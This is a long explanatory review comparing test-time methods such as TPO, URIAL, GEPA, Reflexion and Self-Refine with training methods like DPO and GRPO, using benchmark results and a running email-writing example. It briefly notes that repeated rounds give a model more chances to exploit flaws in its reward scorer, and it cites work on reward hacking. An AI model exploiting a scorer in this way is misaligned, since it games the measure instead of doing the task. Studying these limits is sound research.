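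TPO's lead over DPO on AlpacaEval is probably due mostly to length. Model judges tend to score long answers higher, and TPO's lead falls from 17.4 points on the raw win rate to 0.7 on the win rate adjusted for length. The Arena-Hard figures aren't adjusted for length, so some of TPO's 19-point lead there may also come from longer answers. Length can't explain the 7.8-point lead in mathematics, because a solution is right or wrong however long it is.

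The DPO version answered each question once, while TPO had 15 attempts and a reward model to choose among them. Li and colleagues call the DPO version a fair testbed because both methods learn from the same reward model, but letting it write 15 answers and keep the best would have been a fairer test of written advice against training.

In another experiment, the official version also got two rounds of TPO. It scored 69.5% on Arena-Hard and 71.6% on MATH-500, almost exactly what the model without preference training scored with TPO. On AlpacaEval, the official version stayed ahead by 6 points on the adjusted score and 8 on the raw score, and preference training and TPO worked better together than either did alone.

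### Advice, sampling and the reward model

Picking the best of several answers, known as best-of-N sampling, improves results on its own, so TPO would improve answers even if its advice were useless. To separate the effect of the advice from that of selection, Li and colleagues compared two rounds of TPO with the best of 30 and the best of 60 independent answers. With GPT-4 as the judge, TPO's answer won 65.2% of the time against the best of 30 and 57.5% against the best of 60, although TPO generated only 15 answers.

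The advice therefore seems to help more than a large number of extra attempts, but the margins over sampling 60 answers are small. In a conference poster, Li and colleagues report win rates of 59.3% on AlpacaEval, 53.5% on Arena-Hard and 59.7% on HH-RLHF, a set of prompts for testing helpfulness and harmlessness. With at most 100 questions from each, the 53.5% could easily be due to chance. The comparison also wasn't adjusted for length, and TPO's advice tends to produce longer answers. The benchmark table omits the best of 15, so we can't tell how much of the 25.6-point gain on Arena-Hard came from sampling.

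Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, found the opposite with an equal budget of ten answers. On mathematics, programming and instruction-following tasks, a model wrote one answer and revised it nine times, each time using a critique from a separate judge model, and the judge then picked the best version. The two baselines were the model's single default answer and the judge's pick from ten answers, nine of them random samples. Revision performed 0.4% to 6% worse on average than the better baseline, depending on the judge.

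Two differences might explain the disagreement. TPO goes back to the best answer so far after every round, whereas Zhou and colleagues' models kept revising the latest version, even if it had got worse. TPO's critiques also compare two answers, while the judges critiqued one answer at a time.

There is some evidence that comparing the best answer with the worst helps. Li and colleagues tested a variant that critiques the best answer without showing the worst. This variant also improved over successive rounds, but it fell behind the full method from the second round on. It added little for models that already had preference training. This fits the results for PROSE, where showing a model its own draft beside the user's text worked better than showing the user's text alone. However, Li and colleagues measured the difference using the reward model's own score, and nobody checked whether people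 would notice it.

Adding rounds used answers more efficiently than sampling more answers per round. Four rounds of 5 answers reached about the same reward as two rounds of 15, with 25 answers in total instead of 45, counting the initial batch. The first round brought the largest improvement, and each later round gives the model another chance to exploit flaws in the scorer.

TPO did not depend on one reward model. When Li and colleagues used a different one, the results were within about a point on all the tests in the table. On HH-RLHF, the original reward model even gave this second run a higher score than the first. But both reward models were good at scoring general chat, and the experiment does not show what happens with a bad one. A good general reward model could still be bad for Ana. It might score the padded draft above "Friday at 10?", and TPO would then produce advice to add more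 pleasantries. She would need a scorer that reflects her taste, and building one from seven emails is at least as hard as the original problem.

### Smaller and newer models

TPO failed on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the average reward of the new answers fell with each round. Li and colleagues conclude that a model must be good at following instructions before it can act on its own advice. The program returns the best answer from any round, including the first five answers, which partly protects the user. But if the best answer is one of those five, the critiques did not improve the result, and TPO amounts to best-of-N sampling with extra computation.

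*Test-Time Alignment for Large Language Models via Textual Model Predictive Control* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same small model to compare TPO with several kinds of training. The task is to translate passages of Chinese literature, and the table shows an automatic quality score.

| Version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Into English | Into Russian | Into German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 84.4 | 86.3 | 89.0 |
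| TPO, four rounds | 88.8 | 92.6 | 87.7 |
| Best of 60 answers | 91.0 | 84.9 | 82.7 |
| DPO | 90.2 | 82.2 | 93.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 93.5 | 89.1 | 93.5 |
| TMPC | 94.6 | 91.5 | 91.7 |

TPO beat DPO in one of the three languages and made the German translations worse. DPO lowered the score for Russian, so neither method of learning from comparisons was reliable here. Supervised fine-tuning on good translations improved all three languages. The reward model may have been unreliable in some languages, because choosing the best of 60 answers also lowered the scores for Russian and German.

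TMPC, Wang and colleagues' own method, also leaves the weights unchanged but doesn't use critiques. It saves the best-scoring parts of earlier attempts, such as single sentences, and has the model build new attempts around them. It beat DPO in two of the three languages, and GPT-4 judged its long chat responses better than DPO's. It solved 61% of programming problems, compared with 48% for four rounds of TPO, which suggests that a small model can make better use of good pieces of text than of advice on how to write them.

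*Textual Self-Attention Network* (Mo, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on versions of Llama-3.1-70B compressed to four bits per weight. Five rounds of TPO again beat DPO on XSTest, MATH-500 and length-adjusted AlpacaEval (18.3% against 9.5%). On a newer edition of Arena-Hard, TPO scored slightly below DPO (6.0% against 6.3%). TPO also scored below the official version on that edition of Arena-Hard and on length-adjusted AlpacaEval.

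This supports the original result only weakly, because the scores are strangely low. The official version solved 24% of MATH-500 here and 66.4% in Li and colleagues' experiment. Compression alone seldom lowers scores that much, so the setup probably differed in some other way.

Mo and colleagues also tried TPO on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI that reasons before it answers. Its scores on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard rose by 2 to 3 points, but its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 96% to 95%. A model that already checks its work may have less to gain from written advice. Mo and colleagues' own method, which analyses the four best answers and combines them, raised the Arena-Hard score by 10 points. It also worked on the 8-billion-parameter model that TPO had made worse.

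On Qwen-3-Plus, the same method raised the raw win rate on AlpacaEval from 68.4% to 71.7% but lowered the length-adjusted rate from 65.1% to 57.6%, which again shows why length matters. No one seems to have published a comparison of TPO and preference training on a model newer than Llama 3.1.

### Replacing training with three examples

Before TPO, researchers had asked whether a fixed prompt could replace training. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) first measured what training changes. They had Llama-2-7b-chat write answers, then checked how highly each token was ranked by the base model, which had learned to continue text but had not been trained as an assistant. The chat model's token was the base model's first choice in 77.7% of cases and among its top three in 92.2%.

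The tokens that differed were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" and the beginnings of refusals, and were more common early in an answer. Lin and colleagues concluded that training mainly teaches a model to sound like an assistant, and that its knowledge comes from the base model.

If so, a prompt might be enough. URIAL puts general instructions and three fixed examples before every question. One example asks about renewable energy, one about interrogating a suspect lawfully, and one about torturing a friend who stole money. The answers are friendly and well organised, and the last one declines to help but offers other suggestions. The prompt contains only good answers, so URIAL does not learn from failures as TPO and TICL do.

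GPT models scored the results from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and safety. Mistral-7B averaged 4.63 with URIAL, compared with 4.44 for its official fine-tuned version. Llama-2-70B averaged 4.74 with URIAL, compared with 4.67 for a preference-trained version. The smaller Llama-2-7B did slightly worse with URIAL than with training. Lin and colleagues did not recommend replacing training everywhere, and said it is probably still needed for coding, mathematics and agents.

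Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested URIAL on more models in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024). They used MT-Bench, in which each model answers a question and then a follow-up, and a model judge scores each answer from 1 to 10.

| Base model | First answer: URIAL | First answer: official version | Follow-up: URIAL | Follow-up: official version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
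| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL won on the first answer only for two older models that Lin and colleagues had also tested. From Llama 2 to Llama 3, the official 70B version improved by 1.6 points on the first answer, while URIAL's result hardly changed. URIAL's three examples of good style did not reproduce whatever the developers' training added in that time.

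The follow-ups were poor partly because each example in the prompt had only one question and answer. Adding a second turn to each example raised Llama-3.1-8B's follow-up score from 5.31 to 6.44, still well below the official version's score.

The settings for choosing each token also accounted for much of URIAL's apparent success. With Lin and colleagues' settings, the base version of Mistral-7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first answer without any examples and 7.00 with URIAL.

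Zhao and colleagues then gave prompting and supervised fine-tuning the same examples. With up to 50 examples, the two methods did about equally well on the first answer with Mistral-7B v0.2. With Llama-3.1-8B, prompting did better with 3 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 or more to catch up. But prompting stopped improving after 10 to 30 examples, while fine-tuning kept improving with more. Fine-tuning was also consistently better on follow-ups. These results favour prompting for someone like Ana, who has seven emails, although the experiment tested general question answering and did not involve preference pairs.

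A later method, *RIDE* (2025), chooses and restyles its examples more systematically. With these examples, the base version of Mistral-7B v0.1 beat the official version on three datasets. This is weak evidence against Zhao and colleagues' conclusion, because URIAL had already nearly matched that model.

### Paying for every question

TPO's advice applies to one question, and the program discards it after the answer. If the model opens Ana's email with "I hope this message finds you well" and the advice is to drop that phrase, today's email improves, but tomorrow the model may use it again and need the same correction. TICL would save the explanation and put it in tomorrow's prompt, and DPO would train the lesson into the weights.

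Li and colleagues estimate that training their DPO version takes 72,840 PFLOPs, where one PFLOP is a quadrillion arithmetic operations. TPO takes about 9.3 PFLOPs per question. The paper gives this as less than 0.01% of the training compute, which the poster corrects to 0.013%.

The ratio compares one question with a whole training run, which makes TPO's computation look negligible. After 72,840 / 9.3 ≈ 7,800 questions, TPO has used as much computation as the training. A service that answers a million questions a day would reach that point in about 11 minutes. Counting the computation used to write the answers for the training pairs would delay this somewhat, but probably not beyond the first hour. Ana, who might send ten emails a day, would take more than two years to reach it.

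Users also wait longer. The model can write five answers at the same time, but it can't compare them until they are scored, write advice until it has compared them, or write new answers until it has the advice. Two rounds therefore take seven sequential steps, while a trained model takes one. URIAL avoids nearly all of this because its prompt has only 1,011 tokens and is the same for every question, so the provider can cache it.

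Because TPO discards the advice after each answer, a bad critique can spoil only that answer, which is an advantage over TICL and DPO. TPO is also easy to redirect, since changing the reward model affects the very next answer. This makes it best suited to a few difficult questions, or to preferences that change too often to be worth training on.

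## GEPA: rewriting prompts from failures, compared with reinforcement learning

TPO discards its advice after each answer, but an agent that will retry the same task could keep it. In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), the agent writes a note on what went wrong after a failed attempt, and a program puts the note in the prompt for the next attempt. To save space, the agent usually keeps only its last one to three notes.

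One test used ALFWorld, a text-only simulation of household tasks such as finding a spatula in a drawer. Agents often failed because they thought they were holding an object they had never picked up. With notes, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks over 12 rounds of attempts. Without notes, retrying stopped helping after about the sixth round. In a test on 100 HotpotQA questions, writing a note raised accuracy by 8 points more than rereading the last attempt. This resembles Cho and colleagues' finding that failed drafts need explanations.

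Reflexion depends on accurate information about which attempts failed. In the HotpotQA test, a program compared each answer with the correct one, and the agent retried only the questions it had got wrong, so retries could only raise the score. Without an answer key, a false report of failure would make the agent explain a mistake it had not made, and perhaps abandon a correct answer, while a false report of success would end the attempts too early. Shinn and colleagues list Reflexion's reliance on the model's self-evaluation, or on hand-written rules, as a disadvantage.

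A Reflexion note is also about one task. If Ana's agent notes that Tom's email should not open with a pleasantry, the note helps it redo that email. GEPA turns such lessons into a general instruction for every task of the same kind.

### How GEPA revises a prompt

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, short for "Genetic-Pareto", for improving the prompts of a system that makes one or more calls to a language model. The method needs a set of example tasks and an evaluator that can score the results.

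1. A program divides the examples into a training set and a validation set, and scores the starting prompt on every validation example.
2. The program picks one of the prompts collected so far and runs the system with it on three training examples.
3. The evaluator scores each result and adds a written message, such as a compiler error.
4. A language model reads the prompt, the record of each run and the evaluator's messages. It works out how the prompt contributed to the successes and failures, then writes a new version.
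5. The system tries the same three examples with the new prompt. If the average score rises, the program scores the prompt on the whole validation set and adds it to the collection. Otherwise, the program discards it.
6. Steps 2 to 5 repeat until the budget of rollouts (complete attempts at a task) runs out. The prompt with the highest average validation score wins.

LEAP also draws general lessons from mistakes, but it writes its list of principles once and never revises it. GEPA tests every revision and can build on the ones that work.

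"Pareto" in the name refers to how the program picks a prompt in step 2. Suppose an evaluator has scored three prompts for Ana from 0 to 1 on each of four emails.

| Prompt | To Tom | To another colleague | To a client | Condolences | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Be as short as possible" | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| B: "Be warm to clients" | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C: "Suit the occasion" | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |

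A method that always revises the best prompt overall would pick C every time and never build on what A and B do well. GEPA keeps every prompt that is best on at least one example, unless another prompt is at least as good on every example and better on some. It then picks one at random to revise, with probability proportional to the number of examples it leads. Here it would pick A half the time, and B and C a quarter of the time each.

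In a test on four tasks, GEPA improved the average score by 12.4 points with this rule, by 6.1 points when it always revised the best prompt, and by 5.1 points when it kept the best four.

One of the systems answers HotpotQA questions by searching Wikipedia more than once. Its starting prompt for the second search was only an instruction to produce a query from the question and a summary of the first results. The evaluator's messages listed the relevant documents the system had not yet found. GEPA's final prompt is over a page long and includes the advice to "avoid merely paraphrasing the original question". In its example, the first search found the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, so the model should search for the region.

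### What GRPO learns from

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that changes the model's weights. The model attempts the same task several times, and an evaluator gives each attempt a numerical score. GRPO then calculates how much better or worse each attempt was than the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

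Here $r_i$ is the score of attempt $i$, $\bar{r}$ is the group's average score and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores. Training makes attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely.

Suppose one of four attempts is correct and scores 1, while the others score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so $A_i$ is +1.73 for the correct attempt and −0.58 for each wrong one. If all four fail, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

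GRPO does not use preference pairs, so comparing it with GEPA gives only indirect evidence about DPO. The comparison also mixes two differences, because GEPA puts lessons in a prompt and receives different feedback. When a search misses a document, GRPO receives a lower score, while GEPA's feedback can identify the missing document. Any advantage for GEPA could therefore come from the evaluator's messages as much as from putting the lessons in a prompt.

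### Results on six tasks

In the version of the paper published at ICLR 2026, both methods started from Qwen3 8B, an open model with eight billion parameters. GRPO had 24,000 rollouts for each task. HoVer requires finding the documents needed to check a claim, and IFBench tests whether a model follows precise instructions, such as using a word at least three times. PUPA tests how well a trusted model can get help from an outside model without revealing personal information. AIME and LiveBench-Math contain math problems.

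| Task | Starting prompt | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's lead over GRPO | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | +19.0 | 6,871 |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | +13.7 | 7,051 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | +5.2 | 2,426 |
| IFBench | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | +2.7 | 3,593 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | +0.7 | 1,839 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | −6.0 | 1,839 |

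GEPA's average lead is about 6 points, but more than 90% of it comes from HotpotQA and HoVer. Both tasks use nearly the same search program, and in both the evaluator's feedback lists the missing documents. On the other four tasks, GEPA's average lead is less than a point.

The lead on LiveBench-Math is less than one question out of about 123. GRPO's win on AIME is also uncertain, because the test has only 30 problems, each attempted five times, and the gap is nine answers out of 150.

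The paper claims that GEPA needs up to 35 times fewer rollouts than GRPO, but this figure includes only the rollouts used before GEPA found its best prompt. On IFBench, GEPA found that prompt after 678 rollouts. The full search took 3,593, and the best prompt can't be identified until the search ends. Over full searches, GEPA used 3 to 13 times fewer rollouts than GRPO, which is still a large reduction. GEPA used most of its rollouts for validation.

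GEPA also works on models whose weights are unavailable. It raised GPT-4.1 mini's average on the same six tasks from 53.0 to 65.2, and these runs cost $86 in total.

### Was the training baseline strong enough?

Two results suggest that GRPO could have done better. On HotpotQA, 24,000 rollouts raised the score by only one point, or three of the 300 test questions. On IFBench, the trained model did worse than the untrained one. The instructions in that test differ from those in the training data, so the model may have learned rules that did not apply to the test.

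The paper reports that the researchers manually tried several values for the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, and for two other settings. It does not list those values or describe a systematic search. They trained a LoRA adapter with a learning rate of 0.00001. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) describes training a larger Qwen3 model, also with LoRA, at learning rates 10 to 20 times as high and with 400 to 1,024 attempts per batch, compared with 48 for GEPA's baseline. This shows how far reasonable choices can differ, but it does not prove that the baseline was badly tuned, because the best settings vary between models and tasks.

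The number of weight updates is also unclear. The paper reports 500 training steps, with gradients accumulated over 20 steps before each update. The weights changed 25 times if these are the same kind of step, or about 1,200 times if each of the 20 is a single attempt.

Agrawal and colleagues checked whether LoRA was limiting GRPO's performance. They trained all the weights on a simpler version of HoVer and found a similar gap, so LoRA is unlikely to explain it, at least on HoVer, where GEPA had its second-largest lead.

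The training sets were also small, with 150 examples each for HotpotQA, IFBench and HoVer, and 45 for AIME. GRPO therefore attempted each HotpotQA example 160 times on average. More rollouts on the same examples might not have helped much, but a larger training set might have.

*Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that a bigger training run can reverse the result. Agrawal, GEPA's first author, co-led the work with two others. It also used Qwen3 8B, with a reinforcement learning method that, like GRPO, scores attempts relative to their group.

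| Task | Untrained model | GEPA alone | Reinforcement learning alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a program's output (CodeIO) | 22.8 | 30.2 | 41.4 |
| Hard fact-checking (HoVer-hard) | 2.6 | 10.1 | 19.7 |

GEPA helped on both tasks, but training the weights roughly doubled or more than doubled its gains. The CodeIO result comes after 1,100 steps of 256 rollouts each, or 281,600 in total, nearly 12 times what GRPO had in the original comparison. The paper's abstract now states that prompt optimisation alone typically cannot match the gains from changing the weights. (Optimising both together did best, at 43.7% and 22.9%.)

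GEPA's better result in the first paper probably reflects both a good method and a limited reinforcement learning run. Rewriting prompts can improve scores faster when there are only a few thousand rollouts and the scores come with explanations, but training can reach a higher score with hundreds of thousands of rollouts. The point at which training overtakes prompt rewriting is harder to identify because the two papers used different tasks and training settings.

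No one seems to have published a comparison of GEPA alone and weight training alone at equal compute. *P^2O* (2026) matches the number of rollouts but compares GRPO with a method that trains prompts and weights together. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* limited GEPA to 1,000 evaluations, about as many as in one large batch of reinforcement learning.

A comparison of rollout counts would also be incomplete, because training requires computation to update the weights and GEPA requires a model to write the critiques. In that study, the critiques came from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus, all much more expensive to run than the model that received them.

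### When the new prompt is worse

The starting prompt stays in the collection, and step 6 selects it if no revision has a higher validation score. This should protect users from bad revisions, but validation scores can be misleading. *MAGE* (2026) reports a case with 30 training examples in which GEPA's prompt scored 34.0% on new questions, while the starting prompt scored 62.4%. A group of similar failures had pushed GEPA's prompt towards a narrow strategy. A fixed prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning scored 70.0% without optimisation.

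GEPA can also fill a prompt with details of its examples. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) tracked its prompt for an agent on Terminal-Bench, a collection of tasks that an agent solves by typing commands. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 195, and many of the additions were lessons for individual named tasks, with exact file paths and error messages. These lessons help if the same task comes back, but they do little for a new one. GEPA's instructions encourage this, since they tell the critic to save all "niche and domain specific factual information about the task". For Ana, the prompt might include Tom's meeting times.

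Even a successful prompt revision may teach a model less than the score suggests. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) reports that GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's accuracy on MATH-500 by 5.6 points. The main change was an instruction to give only the final answer in a box after reasoning. This instruction also cut the average response time by 30%, but it doesn't teach any mathematics.

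The evidence is mixed on whether GEPA's prompts transfer between models. Prompts written for Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 mini's average by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts written for GPT-4.1 mini itself. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) found less transfer, with its optimised prompts working best on DeepSeek-V3.2, the model used to optimise them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better with hand-written prompts on both tests. A fact about the task should help any model, but a warning about one model's habits may not help others, as with TICL's prompts.

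GEPA needs tuning too. Its optional merging step, which combines parts of two successful prompts, raised GPT-4.1 mini's average by about a point but lowered Qwen3 8B's by 2.5 points. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Does GEPA Merge Help?*, tried nine configurations and found that merging could help both models with suitable settings.

### What the critic needs to see

GEPA's critic reads whatever attempts the program samples. *What Should the Reflector See?* (Zhou and Cheng, 2026) tested whether the critic would do better with only failures, a mix of failures and successes, or no attempts. The study used a simplified search based on GEPA, with Qwen3.5-9B both answering the questions and writing the new prompts. It therefore tested self-critique, though the answers were scored against known solutions or by automatic checks.

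In each of 20 rounds, the model answered 20 training questions with the current prompt. It then wrote five new prompts, each based on a different group of three answers. A new prompt had to beat the old one on three examples before full validation. The table shows accuracy on new questions for five of the ten conditions, including the starting prompt. OlympiadBench contains competition mathematics, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

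| What the critic saw | LiveBench-Math | OlympiadBench | GPQA | HotpotQA | IFBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt (no critic) | 34.0 | 62.7 | 65.3 | 37.6 | 30.0 | 45.9 |
| Only failures | 67.7 | 70.2 | 62.2 | 36.9 | 32.3 | 53.9 |
| Random answers | 47.3 | 62.9 | 64.9 | 40.2 | 32.5 | 49.6 |
| Balanced failures and successes | 62.2 | 68.9 | 62.7 | 36.9 | 36.2 | 53.4 |
| No answers | 46.3 | 68.2 | 63.3 | 37.6 | 36.5 | 50.4 |

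Showing only failures gave the largest average gain, 8.0 points, but most of it came from LiveBench-Math. On the other four datasets, the average gain was 1.5 points with failures and 2.5 points with no answers. Without answers, the model saw only the task description and the current prompt, so it was guessing at improvements and keeping those that passed the tests. Much of the apparent learning from mistakes may therefore be trial and selection, just as some of TPO's improvement comes from choosing the best of many answers.

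Testing the prompts improved the results. Without the quick check on three examples, the average for prompts written with no answers fell from 50.4% to 47.3%. Zhou and Cheng also had the model choose the most promising new prompt by reading the candidates instead of measuring how well each one worked. This version kept the starting prompt on three of the five datasets and averaged 48.1%, compared with 49.6% when the choice was based on measured scores.

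Validation scores still overstated the gains on some tasks. Across all nine strategies, prompts gained 10.7 points on IFBench's validation examples but only 2.9 on new ones. On GPQA, they gained 4.9 points in validation but lost 1.7 on new questions.

Asking the critic to save facts and formulas had no consistent effect compared with forbidding it. Accuracy was 6.2 points higher on HotpotQA and 2.2 points lower on OlympiadBench.

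Each strategy was searched only once per dataset, so small differences in score are weak evidence that one strategy is better. On HotpotQA, for example, several searches kept the starting prompt, yet their scores ranged from 36.2% to 37.6%. The gap on LiveBench-Math between using failures and using random answers is 20 points, much larger than that 1.4-point range, but another search might not reproduce it.

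### Which parts of the procedure matter

In *Reflective Context Learning*, Vassilyev, Berrios and colleagues (2026) studied the procedure around the critic. They started from ACE, a method that stores lessons as a list of separate rules. After a failure, a critic explains what went wrong, and an editor adds, changes or deletes individual rules. They tested six additions to ACE, first adding each one alone and then removing each from a version with all six.

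The agents were Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Nano. Each took four tests: two sets of coding tasks in simulated apps (AppWorld), one of web research (BrowseComp+) and one of ranking responses by quality (RewardBench2). This gives eight combinations of agent and test. The table shows the average change in points, calculated from the paper's results.

| Addition | Added alone | Removed from the full version |
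|---|---|---|
| The critic classifies the failure, finds its cause and names the missing rule | +3.5 | 0.0 |
| The agent tries each task three times, so the critic can compare a success with a failure | +3.3 | −4.8 |
| The editor sees a running record of earlier changes and the reasons for them | +2.7 | −3.3 |
| The editor uses up to three failures per revision instead of one | +0.9 | −4.0 |
| The agent returns to tasks it failed earlier | +0.8 | −5.0 |
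| The critic sees an extra attempt in which the agent notes which rules it used | −0.7 | −2.6 |

Comparing several attempts at the same task is the most dependable addition. It helped in seven of eight combinations when added alone, and removing it never improved the result. But more than half of the 3.3-point average gain comes from GPT-5.4 Nano on RewardBench2, where accuracy rose from 62.7% to 77.8%. Failed and successful attempts at the same task differ mainly in what the agent did, which makes the cause of the failure easier to find. TPO and TICL use the same kind of contrast.

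That combination also explains the zero in the first row. Removing the structured diagnosis raised Nano's RewardBench2 score by 12.6 points and slightly lowered most of the other scores. Ranking responses is a single judgment, and detailed procedural rules may interfere with it.

The full version beat ACE by 3.2 points on average, slightly less than the gain from the best single addition. GEPA, run with a light budget, scored 1.7 to 9.1 points below the starting prompt in three of the eight combinations. But GEPA beat ACE by nearly 14 points on RewardBench2 with Nano, so neither way of storing lessons is always better.

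The experiment also shows that a prompt can lose a skill, much as a model can during training. Every version of the method solved each of the 57 AppWorld tasks at some point, but none solved all of them at once. Even in the most stable version, about 12% of the tasks at a typical checkpoint were ones the agent had solved within the last five rounds but now failed. A new rule can contradict an old one or distract from it. Keeping a record of earlier edits helped because the editor could see why a rule was there before changing it.

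The benefit of these additions also depends on the starting rules. When Flash Lite started with no rules, it ended at 72.4% on the harder AppWorld tasks with all six additions and at 44.2% without them. When it started with a good set of rules, the difference was 0.9 points.

In the main experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the critiques and edited the rules for two much smaller models, so some of the improvement may come from Opus's greater knowledge. The researchers also tried weaker Claude models in both roles. An Opus critic with a Sonnet editor did best on the harder AppWorld tasks, but on the easier ones and on web research, the small Haiku model was sometimes as good a critic as Opus. In all these tests, the critic had an outside score showing which attempts had failed.

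## Self-critique without a reference answer

Without a score or a reference, a model has to judge for itself whether its output failed. This is harder than giving TICL's yes/no verdict, where the model could compare its draft with an email Ana had written. A new task has no such email. The model can still criticise its draft and try again, which often improves text by general standards but can replace right answers with wrong ones on reasoning tasks.

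### The Self-Refine loop

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, had one model write, criticise and revise:

1. The model writes an answer.
2. The same model criticises it. The prompt includes examples of good feedback, which point to specific phrases and propose a change.
3. The model revises the answer, with its earlier versions and critiques in the prompt.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat up to four times, or until the critique indicates that the answer is good enough. The last version is the output.

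In one example, the model wrote a program that added the numbers from 1 to N in a loop. In its critique, the model described the loop as slow and suggested the formula N(N+1)/2, which it used in the revised program.

The table shows GPT-4's scores in percent. Sentiment reversal means rewriting a review to express the opposite opinion, and constrained generation means using up to 30 given words.

| Task | First answer | With Self-Refine |
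|---|---|---|
| Dialogue replies | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Sentiment reversal | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Constrained generation | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| Code readability | 27.4 | 56.2 |
| Inventing acronyms | 30.4 | 56.0 |
| Making code faster | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| School mathematics | 92.9 | 93.1 |

Madaan and colleagues report an average gain of about 20 points across models and tasks, but this average combines different kinds of scores. The two dialogue figures are shares of a head-to-head comparison, so they add up to 100. If revision had made no difference, each would be about 50, so the improvement is closer to 25 points than to the 49-point difference between them.

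Specific feedback helped more than generic feedback. On sentiment reversal, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none. People also preferred the refined outputs to four independent attempts by the same model, so the benefit did not come only from making more attempts.

Results on math problems barely improved because the model rarely noticed its errors. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" for 94% of the problems. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain rose to more than 5 points.

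Like TPO with a general reward model, self-critique could make Ana's emails worse. The paper illustrates revision with someone who drafts "Send me the data ASAP", worries that it sounds impolite, and adds "could you please" and "at your earliest convenience", which are phrases Ana would remove.

### Self-correction with and without the answer key

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether earlier successes on reasoning tasks depended on access to the right answers. In some of those earlier experiments, as in Reflexion's HotpotQA test, a program stopped the revisions once the answer was right, so the model could not replace it with a wrong one.

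Huang and colleagues ran up to two rounds of criticism and revision, first with this stopping rule and then without it. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model and test | First answer | Revised, stopping when right | Revised without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense (CommonSenseQA) | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, combining facts (HotpotQA) | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
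| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

With the key, every score rose. Without it, every score fell.

Even when the answer key is used, the critiques may contribute little to the gains. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so a program that replaced each wrong answer with a random untried option, up to twice, would fix half of the errors on average. That would raise GPT-3.5 to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reached with self-critique, and GPT-4 to 91%, well above its 85.5% with self-critique.

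GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA collapsed partly because the prompt told it to find problems with its answer. The wrong options are often plausible, so a model prompted to look for a mistake can easily switch to one of them. Huang and colleagues tried more neutral prompts with GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2. The losses were often smaller, but none of the prompts improved accuracy. The GPT-4 tests used only 200 questions each (100 for HotpotQA), so its smaller losses could be due to chance.

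They also objected that earlier experiments compared methods that used different amounts of computation. In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model criticise each other's answers. With nine responses each, debate scored 83.0% on GSM8K and a majority vote among independent answers scored 88.2%.

The other was a weak first prompt. In Self-Refine's constrained generation task, the instruction to use all the words was clear in the feedback but not in the first prompt. When Huang and colleagues added it to the first prompt, ChatGPT's first attempts covered 81.8% of the words, compared with the 67.0% that Madaan and colleagues had reported after revision. Applying Self-Refine to those attempts lowered coverage to 75.1%.

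### Where checking is easier than answering

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed research up to May 2024 in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and found no convincing case of a model correcting itself through prompting alone on general tasks. Models could usually revise well when they had reliable feedback, so the main difficulty was producing that feedback.

The exceptions were tasks where checking an answer is much easier than finding one. If a model lists politicians born in New York, it can check each name separately. In the Game of 24, where the player must combine four numbers to make 24, it only has to do the arithmetic to check an answer. Checking whether a draft email sounds like Ana isn't much easier than writing it, because both require the same knowledge of her style.

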